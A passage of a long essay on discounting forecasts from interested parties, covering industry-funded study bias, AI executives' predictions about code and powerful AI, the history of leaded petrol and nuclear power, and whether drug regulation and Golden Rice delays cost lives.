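*Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) covers 75 papers that compared drug and device studies by who paid for them. This review comes from Cochrane, a network known for strict summaries of medical evidence. Industry-funded studies reported favourable efficacy results 1.27 times as often as other studies. At that ratio, if half of the other studies favoured a product, about 64 percent of the industry-funded ones would. Industry-funded studies also reached favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often, and their conclusions were less likely to agree with their results.

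The usual quality checks did not detect the problem. In the later journal version, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2018), industry studies were no worse at assigning patients to groups or following them up, and they were better at blinding (hiding who is getting the product). The bias probably enters through decisions these checks don't cover, such as comparing a new drug with a weak alternative. Part of the gap may not be bias, if companies mostly pay for large trials of products they have good reason to expect will work. An AI developer can likewise run a test correctly but choose one that favors its model.

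Stock analysts show a larger bias. In 1999 the economists Roni Michaely and Kent Womack studied companies that had just sold shares to the public. Analysts at the bank that had managed the sale issued about 50 percent more "buy" recommendations than analysts elsewhere. A share's price rose 2.8 percent when the bank's own analyst recommended it and 4.4 percent when an outside analyst did. Investors therefore discounted advice from the banks' own analysts, but not enough, because the shares those analysts recommended did worse afterwards. Goedhart, Raj and Saxena of McKinsey found in 2010 that over the previous 25 years analysts had typically forecast profit growth of 10 to 12 percent a year, while actual growth was about 6 percent.

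Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, has found some of the biggest forecasting errors. In 2002 he and his colleagues compared estimated and actual costs for 258 transport projects. Almost nine out of ten cost more than estimated, and the average overrun was 28 percent across all projects and 45 percent for railways. In a 2005 study they found that new railways carried only about half the forecast number of passengers. Together, these averages imply that a typical railway cost nearly three times as much per passenger as its promoters had said, although the two studies covered different sets of projects.

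In a 2023 book with Dan Gardner, Flyvbjerg reports that 8.5 percent of the more than 16,000 projects in his database met their targets for both cost and time, and only 0.5 percent also delivered the promised benefits. Promoters who meet their budgets and deadlines can still be wrong about what people will gain.

Flyvbjerg blames deliberate distortion for much of the error, but selection could produce some of it even if everyone were honest. Suppose ten cities propose railways of equal value and each makes an honest mistake in its forecast. The government will tend to fund the city whose mistake made its railway look best. Investors choosing between AI companies may likewise favor those whose mistakes make them look best.

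There is no standard discount for AI developers' forecasts. Drug studies may show the smallest bias because regulators read them and companies follow a written plan. Nobody checks an essay about the next decade that way, which is a reason to discount it more heavily than a drug study.

### Ninety percent of the code

AI developers have also made predictions that people can check. At the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025, Amodei said he thought AI would be writing 90 percent of code in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve months.

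In *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, checked the first part a little over seven months later. It read the prediction generously, as being about Anthropic alone, and still concluded that it was probably false. AI was writing around 90 percent of the code on some teams, but the average for code that went into the company's shared software was closer to 50 percent. Counting every useful script, including those that people run once and throw away, might bring the average near 90 percent.

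Amodei told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked again, Amodei said it was true on many teams but "not uniformly". Redwood Research was more concerned that he hadn't clearly corrected the record than that the prediction had missed its date, and noted that he had an incentive to make AI progress look fast.

The figures rose quickly after that. In January 2026 Axios reported that AI was doing 90 percent of the programming for Anthropic's products. The same month Boris Cherny, who created its coding tool Claude Code, put the share across the company at "pretty much 100%", according to Fortune (2026). In June Anthropic gave a more careful figure in *When AI builds itself*, saying that AI wrote over 80 percent of the code the company merged in May. The earlier claims may have been based on a different way of counting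 code, or exaggerated.

In Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026), the blogger John Gruber revisited the prediction a year later, expecting to laugh at it. He concluded that AI might well be writing 90 percent of new code everywhere, and that Amodei had been wrong mostly because his remarks were "too facile". So the prediction was late by months, or perhaps a year, but much closer than many people had expected.

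### Powerful AI by 2026

Amodei's 2024 statement that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026" is harder to score because he added that it might take much longer. If 2026 ended without powerful AI, that would not prove him wrong.

In March 2025 Anthropic published a firmer date, late 2026 or early 2027, which is easier to check. Redwood Research knew of no other AI company with an official date. But that same month Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that AI as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners would take another two, three or "maybe four years", and that he was 70 or 80 percent confident. His range was therefore 2027 to 2029, and Anthropic's published date was roughly the early end of it.

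In January 2026 Amodei wrote that powerful AI could be as little as one to two years away, adding "As I wrote in Machines of Loving Grace". That earlier essay had named 2026, which was then a little over a year away. A reader who saw only the newer essay would not have known that the date had slipped by about a year.

By late 2026, powerful AI did not seem to have fully arrived. In November, Zvi wrote in *AI #195* that AI capable of all remote work might or might not arrive within a year. Anthropic's forecast date of "early 2027" was still a few months away.

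Amodei thinks his record is good. He told Patel in February 2026 that the technology had advanced about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two here and there". An error of two years is as long as the whole forecast when the forecast is that powerful AI is two years away, though it would be an excellent result for a forecast made ten years ahead.

### Altman year by year

Altman has made few predictions for single years. In January 2025, he wrote in his post *Reflections* that AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and "materially change the output of companies". Companies did start to use agents in 2025, but it is much less clear that the agents changed what companies produced, since the share of large firms reporting any effect on profits was no higher in McKinsey's 2026 survey than the year before.

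*The Gentle Singularity*, published five months later, adds only a little to his record. He wrote that agents capable of real cognitive work had arrived in 2025, but by June that was more a description than a prediction. His forecast of robots in 2027 can't be checked yet. His forecast of novel insights in 2026 is his one clear success, and one is too few to estimate how reliable he is.

In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared many people's forecasts with 18 months of progress. He concluded that AI company leaders had been only a little too optimistic, and suggested reading their "six months" as six to 18 months. By his rule, AI should have been writing 90 percent of code by September 2026 at the latest, which fits what happened fairly well.

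The leaders also disagree about when human-level AI, or something close to it, will arrive. In Lockwood's list of their forecasts, Amodei's dates begin in 2026, Hassabis expected it to start emerging between 2030 and 2035, and the head of the Chinese company Baidu thought it was more than ten years away. All three sell AI, so a sales motive alone can't explain the dates they give.

### Capabilities and benefits

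Nearly all of these predictions are about what AI can do. There are very few dated predictions about people being better off, and most of those aren't due until the 2030s. The closest to an early test is the date Hassabis gave for Isomorphic's first clinical trials. The company missed that date, but even starting the trials would have been only a step towards a benefit.

A developer's past success with capabilities should raise confidence in a promised benefit only slightly. Suppose a cure needs both a stronger model and successful trials. A reader gives the model a 50 percent chance of arriving on time and the trials a 20 percent chance of succeeding if it does, so the cure has a 10 percent chance. If the developer's good record persuades the reader to raise the first figure to 80 percent, the chance of a cure rises to only 16 percent, because the record contains no information about trials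 and the second figure stays the same.

For example, Amodei could have been exactly right about the share of code that AI would write, and customers might still have noticed little difference. Redwood Research guessed that even if AI wrote 90 percent of Anthropic's code, the company's engineers would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very low value. Demirer and colleagues found a similar gap between the code that developers wrote and the software they released.

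### Why insiders deserve a hearing

The people who run AI companies know things that outsiders don't. An outside expert forecasting progress in mathematics in early September 2026 could not have known that OpenAI had an unreleased model that would soon produce a claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem.

Some insiders also recognised the main trend early. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that he and his future co-founders measured how AI improved with more computing power and data when a model cost $1,000 or $10,000 to train. In about 2019 and 2020, they predicted that the trend would continue up to models costing billions. Many people inside and outside OpenAI disagreed, but the trend continued. By 2025 Amodei had an interest in recounting this prediction, but it was still correct.

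Independent experts have done worse on some of the same questions. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. Its paper *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best model to solve 14 percent of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems, in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent after the survey closed. The institute concluded that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress, as experts and superforecasters had done on three earlier tests.

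Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) also reported that the median expert on the same panel gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. These are seven famous problems in mathematics, including the Riemann hypothesis. A computer-checked proof by Alpöge and Claude followed about a year later. The proof is consistent with a 60 percent forecast, but its early arrival suggests that the experts underestimated the pace of progress. The researchers also noted that most of the panel's forecasts fell far short of AI leaders' warnings.

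A reader who had trusted only the independent experts would therefore have been too sceptical about capabilities. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median superforecaster expected human-level AI in 2047, if it comes this century. Amodei's dates are 2027 or 2028. The experts' recent mistakes are a good reason to expect human-level AI well before 2047, but they don't show that Amodei's dates are right.

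The experts' mistakes also don't show that they are too pessimistic about medicine. Forecasters surveyed in 2022 underestimated AI progress through mid-2025 but overestimated improvements in climate technology. A better model is enough to make progress on a programming test, but cleaner energy needs factories and equipment, and new medicines are more like energy in this respect.

Insiders are most useful when they say precisely what they measured. Redwood Research distrusts Amodei's off-the-cuff remarks but believes specific claims in Anthropic's system cards (the technical reports that come with its models), because more people at the company check those claims.

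### Five questions to ask

A reader who meets a promise from an AI developer can ask the following.

1. **Date.** By when should the benefit arrive, and what would count as a failure?
2. **Condition.** What has to happen first?
3. **Mechanism.** Which steps lead from better AI to the benefit, and how long does each take?
4. **Independent estimate.** What do informed people with nothing to sell expect?
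5. **Cost of being wrong.** What would the speaker lose?

Amodei's September 2026 claim that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years is a good one to test.

The forecast has a date, September 2036, though the word "could" makes it loose. He also doesn't say which diseases are major or whether a lifelong treatment counts as a cure. If heart disease, Alzheimer's and most cancers still killed many people in 2036, most readers would reasonably say he was wrong.

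He states no condition, although his 2024 predictions depended on powerful AI having arrived and on everything going right.

The best part of his case is his argument for faster discoveries and shorter trials, which he makes in the 2024 essay but not in the later one. Readers can judge that argument on its merits without trusting him, so his interest as a seller matters much less here. Faster discoveries are plausible, but shorter trials are doubtful for diseases that develop slowly.

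Independent estimates of the whole claim are scarce, but we can make a rough one from past progress. Hepatitis C has become routinely curable since about 2014, and few other major diseases have had comparable advances in that time. Amodei's forecast requires advances of that size against most of them within a decade.

Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports an AI forecasting system's estimate for a much smaller goal, a 7 percent chance that respiratory infections in the United States will fall by half by 2040. The system's reasons included the more than 200 viruses that cause colds, the time needed for trials, and the difficulty of getting people to use a nasal spray regularly for a mild illness. The comparison is loose because the estimate assumes no dramatic acceleration from AI and colds are not a major disease. The company that built the system also has a product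 to promote.

Amodei would lose fairly little by being wrong. Nobody can sue him over the essay, and he will be free to sell shares long before 2036. He does risk his reputation, and he joked in 2025 that if AI stalled, people would spend the next ten years laughing at him. Redwood Research points to a more serious harm. A wrong forecast could reduce people's trust in what Anthropic says about AI, and the company's plan for reducing catastrophic risk depends partly on that trust.

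Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 5 percent chance that most major diseases will have cures by 2036. If Amodei's promise is like that of the seller at the start, it should raise the reader's estimate only to about 6 percent. A reader who finds his argument about discoveries and trials convincing can go considerably higher, but because of the argument, not because the head of Anthropic made it.

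He could make the claim much stronger by naming a few diseases and the trials that must be under way by the end of 2028 for the prediction to stay on course. Redwood Research asks for short-term predictions of this kind about AI's capabilities. It promises to praise chief executives who make them, so that nobody concludes from its criticism that vague predictions are safer.

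## Leaded petrol and nuclear power

It will take years to find out whether AI developers are right about medicine and wealth, but two older promises are easier to judge. In the 1920s, the makers of leaded petrol said it was too useful to give up over unproven dangers, and in the 1950s the head of America's nuclear programme predicted almost free electricity. Leaded petrol worked well in engines but poisoned people for most of a century. Nuclear electricity never became almost free, but nuclear power has killed far fewer people than coal, and some writers think excessive regulation kept it from saving many more lives.

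### An "apparent gift of God"

An engine gets more work out of its fuel if it compresses the mixture of petrol and air harder before the spark. With ordinary petrol, high compression caused "knock", in which the mixture burned far too fast, and this could damage the engine. In December 1921, researchers at General Motors (GM) found that adding a few grams of tetraethyl lead to each gallon, at a cost of about a cent, stopped the knock. The additive went on sale in February 1923, and the next year GM and Standard Oil of New Jersey set up the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation to market it.

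Lead was already a well-known poison. *A 'Gift of God'?* (Rosner and Markowitz, 1985) recounts that in 1922 the US Surgeon General asked the chemical company DuPont, GM's partner, about the risk to the public. Thomas Midgley, who led GM's research on the additive, replied that the question had received "very serious consideration" but that there were no experimental data. GM then paid the US Bureau of Mines to run tests, under contracts that eventually let Ethyl approve the results before publication.

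In late October 1924, five of the 49 workers at a Standard Oil plant that processed the lead additive died, and 35 others became severely ill, some with hallucinations. New York City, Philadelphia and several states banned leaded petrol. The day after the fifth death, the Bureau of Mines announced that it had found no danger to the public.

The Surgeon General called a conference in Washington for 20 May 1925. The US Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference to Determine Whether or Not There Is a Public Health Question* (1925) record that Frank Howard, speaking for Ethyl, called the additive an "apparent gift of God". Many people then feared that America would run out of oil, and Howard said the additive would make a gallon of petrol go perhaps 50 percent further, and eventually 100 percent. He said that giving it up "merely because of our fears" would be a blunder and that the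 companies had to go by "not fears but facts". Grace Burnham of the Workers' Health Bureau, a labour group, answered that it "was not a gift of God when those 11 men were killed". She was counting deaths at several plants, and historians still give different totals.

Howard was right to ask for facts, but the companies had done little to get them. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, told the conference that the companies had approached him and other scientists in 1922 but dropped the matter after the scientists asked to investigate independently.

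Henderson thought a company should have to show that such a substance was harmless before selling it, while most of the public health experts wanted proof of harm before supporting a ban. Waiting for such proof works badly with a slow poison. According to *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*, Henderson had warned a month before the conference that lead poisoning would develop "so insidiously" that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government noticed.

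### A nine-month pause

No federal agency had the power to ban the additive, and Ethyl had already suspended sales before the conference. Two health experts proposed keeping sales suspended while a committee studied the danger, if possible until January. Howard was inclined to agree that sales should stop, but he objected "most strenuously" to the conference saying so. In its final resolution, the conference only praised the company's decision to suspend sales.

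Francis Patterson, a Pennsylvania health official, asked where the committee would get its medical evidence if nobody sold the product. Supporters of the suspension replied that the committee could still supply selected garages for tests.

Production stopped for more than nine months, longer than the two experts had asked for, but the committee learned little in that time. It examined 252 men, of whom 134 drove or serviced cars that ran on leaded petrol. If the petrol had made one in 200 such men seriously ill, the committee would have had about an even chance of seeing no cases. It studied no children, and none of the drivers had used the fuel for more than about two years. In January 1926 it found "no good grounds" for a ban, provided that regulations controlled how companies distributed and used the petrol.

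The committee knew the study's limits. It warned that years of wider use might cause chronic disease, and urged Congress to pay for more research. Congress did not, and for about 40 years most of the research came from Robert Kehoe, Ethyl's medical director. A proper investigation of a slow poison could start during the nine-month pause but needed more time to finish.

### Did anyone need leaded petrol?

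Kovarik (2005) shows in *ETHYL* that Midgley and his colleagues knew of several alternatives to lead for preventing engine knock, although Midgley said in 1925 that none were known to science. Petrol mixed with 10 to 20 percent alcohol also resisted knock, and about two dozen other countries used such blends, according to a US government report from the week before the conference. Within months of the conference, Howard wrote privately that blends with benzene were "equal or superior" to Ethyl's petrol at preventing knock.

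These alternatives had disadvantages. Midgley had calculated that a fifth of the petrol market would bring in $36 million a year at 3 cents a gallon, which implies a total market of 6 billion gallons. Blending 10 percent alcohol into all of it would have taken 600 million gallons of alcohol a year, whereas leaded petrol needed only 3 cubic centimetres of additive per gallon. Benzene can cause leukaemia. But refiners were also learning to make petrol that knocked less, and fears of an oil shortage eased when companies opened large new fields in the late 1920s. The country could probably have waited several years for a safer solution.

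The companies were in more of a hurry. In 1923 Irénée du Pont, the head of DuPont, told his technical director that "every day saved means one day advantage over possible competition".

Drivers did get the benefit of more powerful engines. A navy officer told the conference that leaded fuel was the only satisfactory aircraft fuel his service had. But Henderson pointed out that the proposed suspension applied to sales to the general public and would not have affected aircraft.

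### The harm, and the slow withdrawal

By the late 1970s, nearly 80 percent of American children aged six months to five years had more than 10 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood, according to *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century*. US health authorities now recommend action at 3.5. McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022), in *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*, estimate that lead had lowered Americans' IQs by a total of about 824 million points by 2015, or roughly 2.6 points per person. Some of that lead came from paint and other sources besides petrol.

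The US Environmental Protection Agency first proposed limits on lead in petrol on health grounds in February 1972. *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead* explains that the agency did not think the law required irrefutable evidence of harm. That view was much closer to Henderson's than to his opponents'. Leaded petrol had almost disappeared from American filling stations by 1986 and was banned completely for road vehicles in 1996, 71 years after the conference. Algeria was the last country to stop selling it, in July 2021.

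The United Nations Environment Programme's *Era of leaded petrol over, eliminating a major threat* (2021) cites an estimate that banning leaded petrol prevents more than 1.2 million premature deaths a year. The estimate comes from a model, not a count of deaths, but people's exposure to lead has clearly fallen. The University of Utah's *Banning lead in gas worked. The proof is in our hair* reports that lead in hair samples fell from as much as 100 parts per million to less than 1 in 2024.

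### "Too cheap to meter"

Lewis Strauss chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, the federal agency that both promoted and regulated nuclear power. On 16 September 1954 he told science writers in New York that their children would have "electrical energy too cheap to meter", a phrase Altman later borrowed for AI. Strauss also predicted an end to great famines and "a lifespan far longer than ours".

Some defenders of nuclear power say Strauss meant fusion, which joins light atoms and still does not supply any electricity grid. They say he couldn't mention it because the government's fusion research was secret. Thomas Wellock, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's historian, writes in the agency's *Too Cheap to Meter* that he found no evidence for this in Strauss's papers. When reporters asked Strauss a few days later about commercial power from "atomic piles", reactors that split atoms, he repeated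 the prediction and said the day might be "close at hand". A year later he called fusion a very distant prospect. Wellock concludes that Strauss meant ordinary nuclear power but was speaking only for himself, as he had told his audience.

The electricity industry disliked the phrase. The president of a Cleveland utility called it "a myth" because fuel made up so little of a customer's bill. If fuel is a fifth of the bill, free fuel makes electricity only a fifth cheaper, because customers still have to pay for power stations, cables and staff. Nuclear power stations use cheap fuel but are very expensive.

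Strauss did not use his prediction to argue for building nuclear power fast. In June 1956 he opposed a large government programme of nuclear power stations and said "We are not engaged in a kilowatt race", according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Development of Atom Power*.

The main dispute over the rules at the time was about who would pay for an accident. Manufacturers and utilities told Congress that they would not build large reactors if a single accident could ruin them financially. In March 1957 Strauss's agency published a study that put the worst case at 3,400 deaths and $7 billion of property damage. That September the Price–Anderson Act limited total liability for an accident to $560 million, of which the government would pay up to $500 million. The limit was only 8 percent of the worst-case property damage, so the public bore most of the risk of a disaster. Congress passed the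 scheme for ten years but has kept renewing it, most recently until 2065.

Cristian Trout, who writes about AI and insurance, argued in 2024 that AI law should copy parts of this arrangement. Frontier developers would have limited liability for catastrophes, but victims would not have to prove negligence, and the developers would have to carry insurance.

Nuclear power did not become cheap. The Congressional Budget Office reported in 2008 that 75 American reactors begun between 1966 and 1977 had cost, on average, about three times their original estimates. Two reactors at Vogtle in Georgia began operating in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late, and cost around $35 billion, compared with an early estimate of $14 billion. Nuclear power still supplies nearly a fifth of American electricity and about two-thirds of France's. It has therefore delivered much of the promised energy, but at a much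 higher price than Strauss predicted.

### Did regulation cost lives?

Smoke from coal-fired power stations kills people through heart and lung disease. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen of NASA estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths by replacing fossil fuels. A rule that stopped a utility from building a reactor could therefore lead to deaths, even if regulators only wanted to prevent accidents.

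The physicist Bernard Cohen argued in 1990 that American regulators kept changing the safety requirements, even for half-built plants, so builders had to redo finished work. He thought this had roughly quadrupled the cost of a plant, not counting inflation. In 2017 Peter Lang calculated that if early trends in cost and construction had continued, nuclear power could have prevented up to 9.5 million more deaths. In his manifesto, Andreessen says the precautionary principle was invented to stop nuclear power, and calls this "perhaps the most catastrophic mistake in Western society in my lifetime". His history is doubtful, since scholars usually trace the principle to West German environmental policy, where air pollution was a major concern.

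A rough calculation shows why the argument deserves attention. A large reactor produces about 8 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, and Markandya and Wilkinson estimated in 2007 that coal power in Europe caused about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour. If coal supplies that electricity instead, delaying one reactor by a year causes about 200 deaths, and delaying 100 reactors causes about 20,000. An expert group convened by United Nations agencies estimated that the 1986 Chernobyl disaster might eventually kill 4,000 of the most exposed people, though other estimates are much higher. On these figures, a one-year delay to 100 reactors would have to prevent five such disasters to offset the deaths from coal. If gas replaced the nuclear power instead, the delay would cause about a tenth as many deaths.

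But regulation only partly explains the high costs. Growth in American demand for electricity slowed sharply after 1973, interest rates rose, and utilities cancelled more than 100 planned reactors. Eash-Gates and colleagues found in 2020 that more than half of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987 came from things other than the reactor hardware, such as supervising workers, though some of that supervision may have been due to regulation. They also found that the cost of containment buildings, which keep radioactive material in during an accident, had more than doubled by 2017, and that safety rules explained only part of the rise. The expensive requirement for these buildings proved useful at Three Mile Island in 1979, when one held in nearly all the radioactive material after part of a reactor core melted.

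Haste also contributed to the rising cost of American reactors. In the 1960s, utilities ordered reactors several times larger than any in operation, before builders had learned much from the smaller ones. France later built more than 50 reactors in about two decades, mostly to a few standard designs, and its costs rose much less. Building reactors sooner would have saved lives wherever they replaced coal, but the French experience suggests that repeating the same design was a better way to build them sooner than rushing into new designs.

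### The danger of choosing only failures

Writers who fear new technology can cite leaded petrol, and those who fear regulation can cite nuclear power, but neither example shows how often new products turn out to be harmful or rules turn out to be too strict.

*Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline* treats leaded petrol as a classic case of adopting a "promising but unproven new technology" and gives chlorofluorocarbons, the refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer, as another example. Midgley led the development of both, so the two cases are less independent than they look. Chlorofluorocarbons also replaced refrigerants, such as sulphur dioxide, that were dangerous when they leaked.

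Suppose experts warn about 100 new products, of which 20 turn out to be harmful. Manufacturers dismiss the warnings about 18 of the 20 harmful products and 72 of the 80 harmless ones. The rate is 90 percent in both groups, so a manufacturer's dismissal doesn't help predict whether a product is harmful. A historian who studies only the harmful products could wrongly conclude that it does. Someone who studies only useful products that regulators delayed can make the same mistake in reverse.

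Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner tried to avoid this problem in a 2013 report for the European Environment Agency. They examined 88 cases in which critics said regulators had acted on a false alarm, and judged that only four were false alarms. This is good evidence against the idea that most warnings are baseless, although the cases came from critics' complaints and were not a random sample. It doesn't settle the argument about nuclear power, because a rule can address a real danger and still be much too strict.

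A fairer method is to choose cases by what people knew at the time, before looking at how they turned out. At the 1925 conference, Patterson compared leaded petrol with lead storage batteries, which also endangered the workers who made them. Batteries have poisoned people too, but their lead stays in one place and can be recycled, whereas car exhaust spread lead through cities. Alice Hamilton, a leading expert on lead poisoning, made a similar point that day, asking how anyone could control the whole country as they might control a factory. That difference was a good reason to treat the two products differently, and people could see it in 1925.

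## New drugs, Golden Rice and self-driving cars

People who say that caution leads to deaths have better evidence from new drugs, Golden Rice and self-driving cars than from nuclear power. In 1962 the United States began to require more proof before a new drug could be sold, and an economist calculated what patients lost as a result. Two other economists estimated how many years of healthy life Indians lost while waiting for Golden Rice, which is genetically modified. Self-driving cars have now covered enough miles without a driver for their makers to compare their crashes with those of human drivers.

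### Proof that a drug works

Before 1962, the FDA could reject a new drug only if its maker had failed to show that it was safe, and the agency had at most 180 days to decide. In 1959, Senator Estes Kefauver began hearings on expensive new drugs that, according to critics, often worked no better than old ones. A 1962 law made companies prove that a drug did what they claimed, removed the deadline, and gave the FDA control over trials in people. Congress might not have passed it without thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects in Europe, although the FDA had kept thalidomide off the American market under the old law.

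Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, found that companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical entities (drugs made of a single new chemical) a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. The law can't explain all of that drop, because the number had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed. Peltzman therefore estimated how many drugs companies would have introduced without it. In his model, companies introduce more drugs when sales of medicines and doctors' services have been growing, and fewer when many drugs are already available. The model fitted the years up to 1962 well and predicted a recovery to about 41 new drugs a year, so he attributed the loss of about 25 a year to the law.

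That recovery is only a prediction from 15 years of data, but a comparison with Britain gives it some support. The United States introduced 13 percent more new drugs than Britain in 1960–61, but only about half as many in 1966–71. Companies in both countries could draw on the same science, so a worldwide shortage of ideas would not explain the change.

Peltzman then put a value on the missing drugs using consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers would have been willing to pay and what they did pay. With a straight demand curve,

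surplus = ½ × (highest price anyone would pay − actual price) × quantity sold.

By this measure, each year's new drugs were worth $51.9 million a year to patients before the law and $9.9 million after it. Patients lost the $42 million difference in every year they would have used the missing drugs. At a discount rate of 10 percent, the present value of the loss from each year's missing drugs was $42 million/0.10, or $420 million. After adjustments, he put the loss at $300 million to $400 million a year. He compared the law's net effect to a tax of 5 to 10 percent on all prescriptions.

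The law was also meant to save patients money on drugs that don't work. Peltzman reasoned that doctors fooled by advertising into prescribing useless drugs would have stopped after a few years of experience. But the new drugs of 1960 to 1962 had the same market share, 8.3 percent, four years after their introduction as after one. He concluded that patients had wasted very little money on ineffective drugs.

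This is the weakest part of his argument, because doctors often can't tell from their own patients whether a drug works. Many people recover without treatment, and others get worse despite taking a good drug. The deadly heart-rhythm drugs stayed in use for this reason until the 1989 trial. A drug can therefore sell steadily even if it doesn't work. If doctors were wrong about the drugs, Peltzman also overestimated what patients lost, because he inferred the value of the missing drugs from what doctors had prescribed.

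He checked his result against expert opinion. By his strict reading of a guide from the American Medical Association, 8 of 80 new drugs from 1960–62 had not been shown to work, compared with 2 of 94 from 1964–70. Even on pessimistic assumptions, the law saved patients at most about $139 million a year on useless drugs, well below his estimate of what the law cost them.

But this check covered only new chemical entities. Before the law, companies also introduced about 298 other new products a year, mostly combinations of existing drugs, and Peltzman left open whether the law had helped buyers of these products. It probably helped some of them. The law also applied to drugs that the FDA had approved since 1938, and the agency asked the National Academy of Sciences to review them. By 1984 the FDA had found about 1,050 of more than 3,400 products ineffective.

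Peltzman's main estimate also leaves out unusually harmful and unusually valuable drugs, which have the largest effect on how many lives are saved or lost. In the 1970s William Wardell, a clinical pharmacologist, showed that many drugs reached British patients years before American ones, a delay that became known as the "drug lag". He estimated that practolol, a heart drug on sale in Britain, could save about 10,000 Americans a year. But practolol damaged some patients' eyes and scarred the lining of the abdomen, and its maker withdrew it from general use in 1975. The FDA approved a related drug, timolol, for heart-attack survivors in 1981. Americans avoided practolol's side effects, but some probably died because they had no such drug in the meantime.

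Seidman, a political scientist, wrote that policymakers gave such calculations an "exceedingly chilly" reception. Congress kept the requirement to prove that drugs work, but in 1992 it let the FDA charge companies fees and hire more reviewers, which greatly shortened reviews. Some of the lag therefore came from a shortage of staff, and the government could remove that part without accepting weaker evidence. *Peltzman Revisited* adds that the accelerated approval of COVID vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits, partly because it helped the whole economy.

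### Golden Rice

In 2000 a team led by Ingo Potrykus and Peter Beyer announced that they had added genes to rice so that the grain contained beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. *Time* magazine put Potrykus on its cover and said the rice could save a million children a year. Wesseler and Zilberman (2014) report in *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition* that lack of vitamin A blinds 250,000 to 500,000 children a year, and that more than half of them die within a year of losing their sight.

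The economists Wesseler and Zilberman estimated what India lost because farmers could not plant Golden Rice from 2002, when its developers had expected it to be ready. They measured the loss in disability-adjusted life years, which count both early death and time in poor health. India lost about 2.3 million such years annually to vitamin A deficiency. On a pessimistic assumption, Golden Rice would have prevented about 204,000 of them, or 9 percent, each year, and 2.04 million over ten years. Their headline figure of 1.42 million is lower because they discounted later years by 3 percent annually.

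They also calculated that the Indian government, to give up these benefits, must have thought approval would cost at least $1.7 billion, or $199 million a year. They call this cost the economic power of the opposition. They inferred it by assuming that the rice was available and the government was holding it back.

The main dispute is over whether Golden Rice was available. Stone and Glover (2016), in *Disembedding grain*, note that the Philippines was the only country where release was in prospect. They found little evidence that activists were to blame for the delay, according to WashU's *Genetically modified Golden Rice falls short on lifesaving promises*. In WashU's *No clear path for Golden Rice to reach consumers*, they call the claim that the rice was basically ready in 2002 "silly".

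The breeding history mostly supports them. The first version had only 1.6 micrograms of beta-carotene per gram, and it took researchers until 2005 to produce one with roughly 20 times as much. Breeders at the International Rice Research Institute (IRRI) in the Philippines also had to cross the new genes into varieties that local farmers would grow. The Ecologist's *Golden rice* reports that IRRI received its first seeds in 2001 and was running confined field trials by 2008. More than 14 years after the work began, the best lines still produced less grain than the same rice without the new genes.

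Wesseler and Zilberman (2016), in *Golden Rice*, replied that regulation had slowed the breeding. Each insertion of new genes needs its own expensive approval, so developers chose one insertion and crossed it into many varieties. Without that expense, they could have tested many insertions at once. Later research gives this reply some support. In 2017 Indian scientists reported that one leading insertion had interrupted a gene that rice needs to grow normally, and IRRI had by then switched to another. Testing several in parallel might have revealed the problem years earlier.

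The estimate depends heavily on how quickly breeders would have succeeded under lighter rules, which nobody knows. Each year they would have needed anyway reduces the loss caused by regulation by about 204,000 life years. If a good variety could have been ready in 2009, India's loss from regulation by the start of 2012 would still be terrible, but it would be about 612,000 life years rather than 2.04 million.

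Opponents did delay Golden Rice later. Protesters destroyed a trial plot in the Philippines in 2013. Philippine regulators found no health risk in the rice as food or animal feed, according to an opinion piece carried by SEARCA, a regional agricultural centre. In 2021 the Philippines became the first country to let farmers grow it. But in April 2024 the country's Court of Appeals revoked the permit and ordered a halt until the developers showed that the rice was safe.

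Even with a permit, the rice might not have spread quickly. GMWatch, a group that campaigns against genetically modified crops, says guidelines for certifying the seed were still unfinished in November 2023. It also cites a survey by Stone and colleagues, who concluded that farmers would not plant the rice without special incentives because newer varieties yielded more.

The size of the health benefit is also less certain than the estimate of life years suggests. A 2012 feeding study found that a small daily portion of the rice could supply about 60 percent of the vitamin A a child needs. The journal later retracted the study because the researchers could not show they had obtained proper consent and ethical approval, though nobody showed that the measurements were wrong. In 2017 IRRI said it still had to show that the rice improved people's vitamin A levels in ordinary communities.

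### Self-driving cars

In 2017, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, a research organisation, compared hundreds of possible futures to study how safe self-driving cars should be before people could buy them. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of these futures.

| | Release early | Wait until nearly perfect |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
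| Safety at that time | 10 percent safer than the average human driver | Almost perfect |
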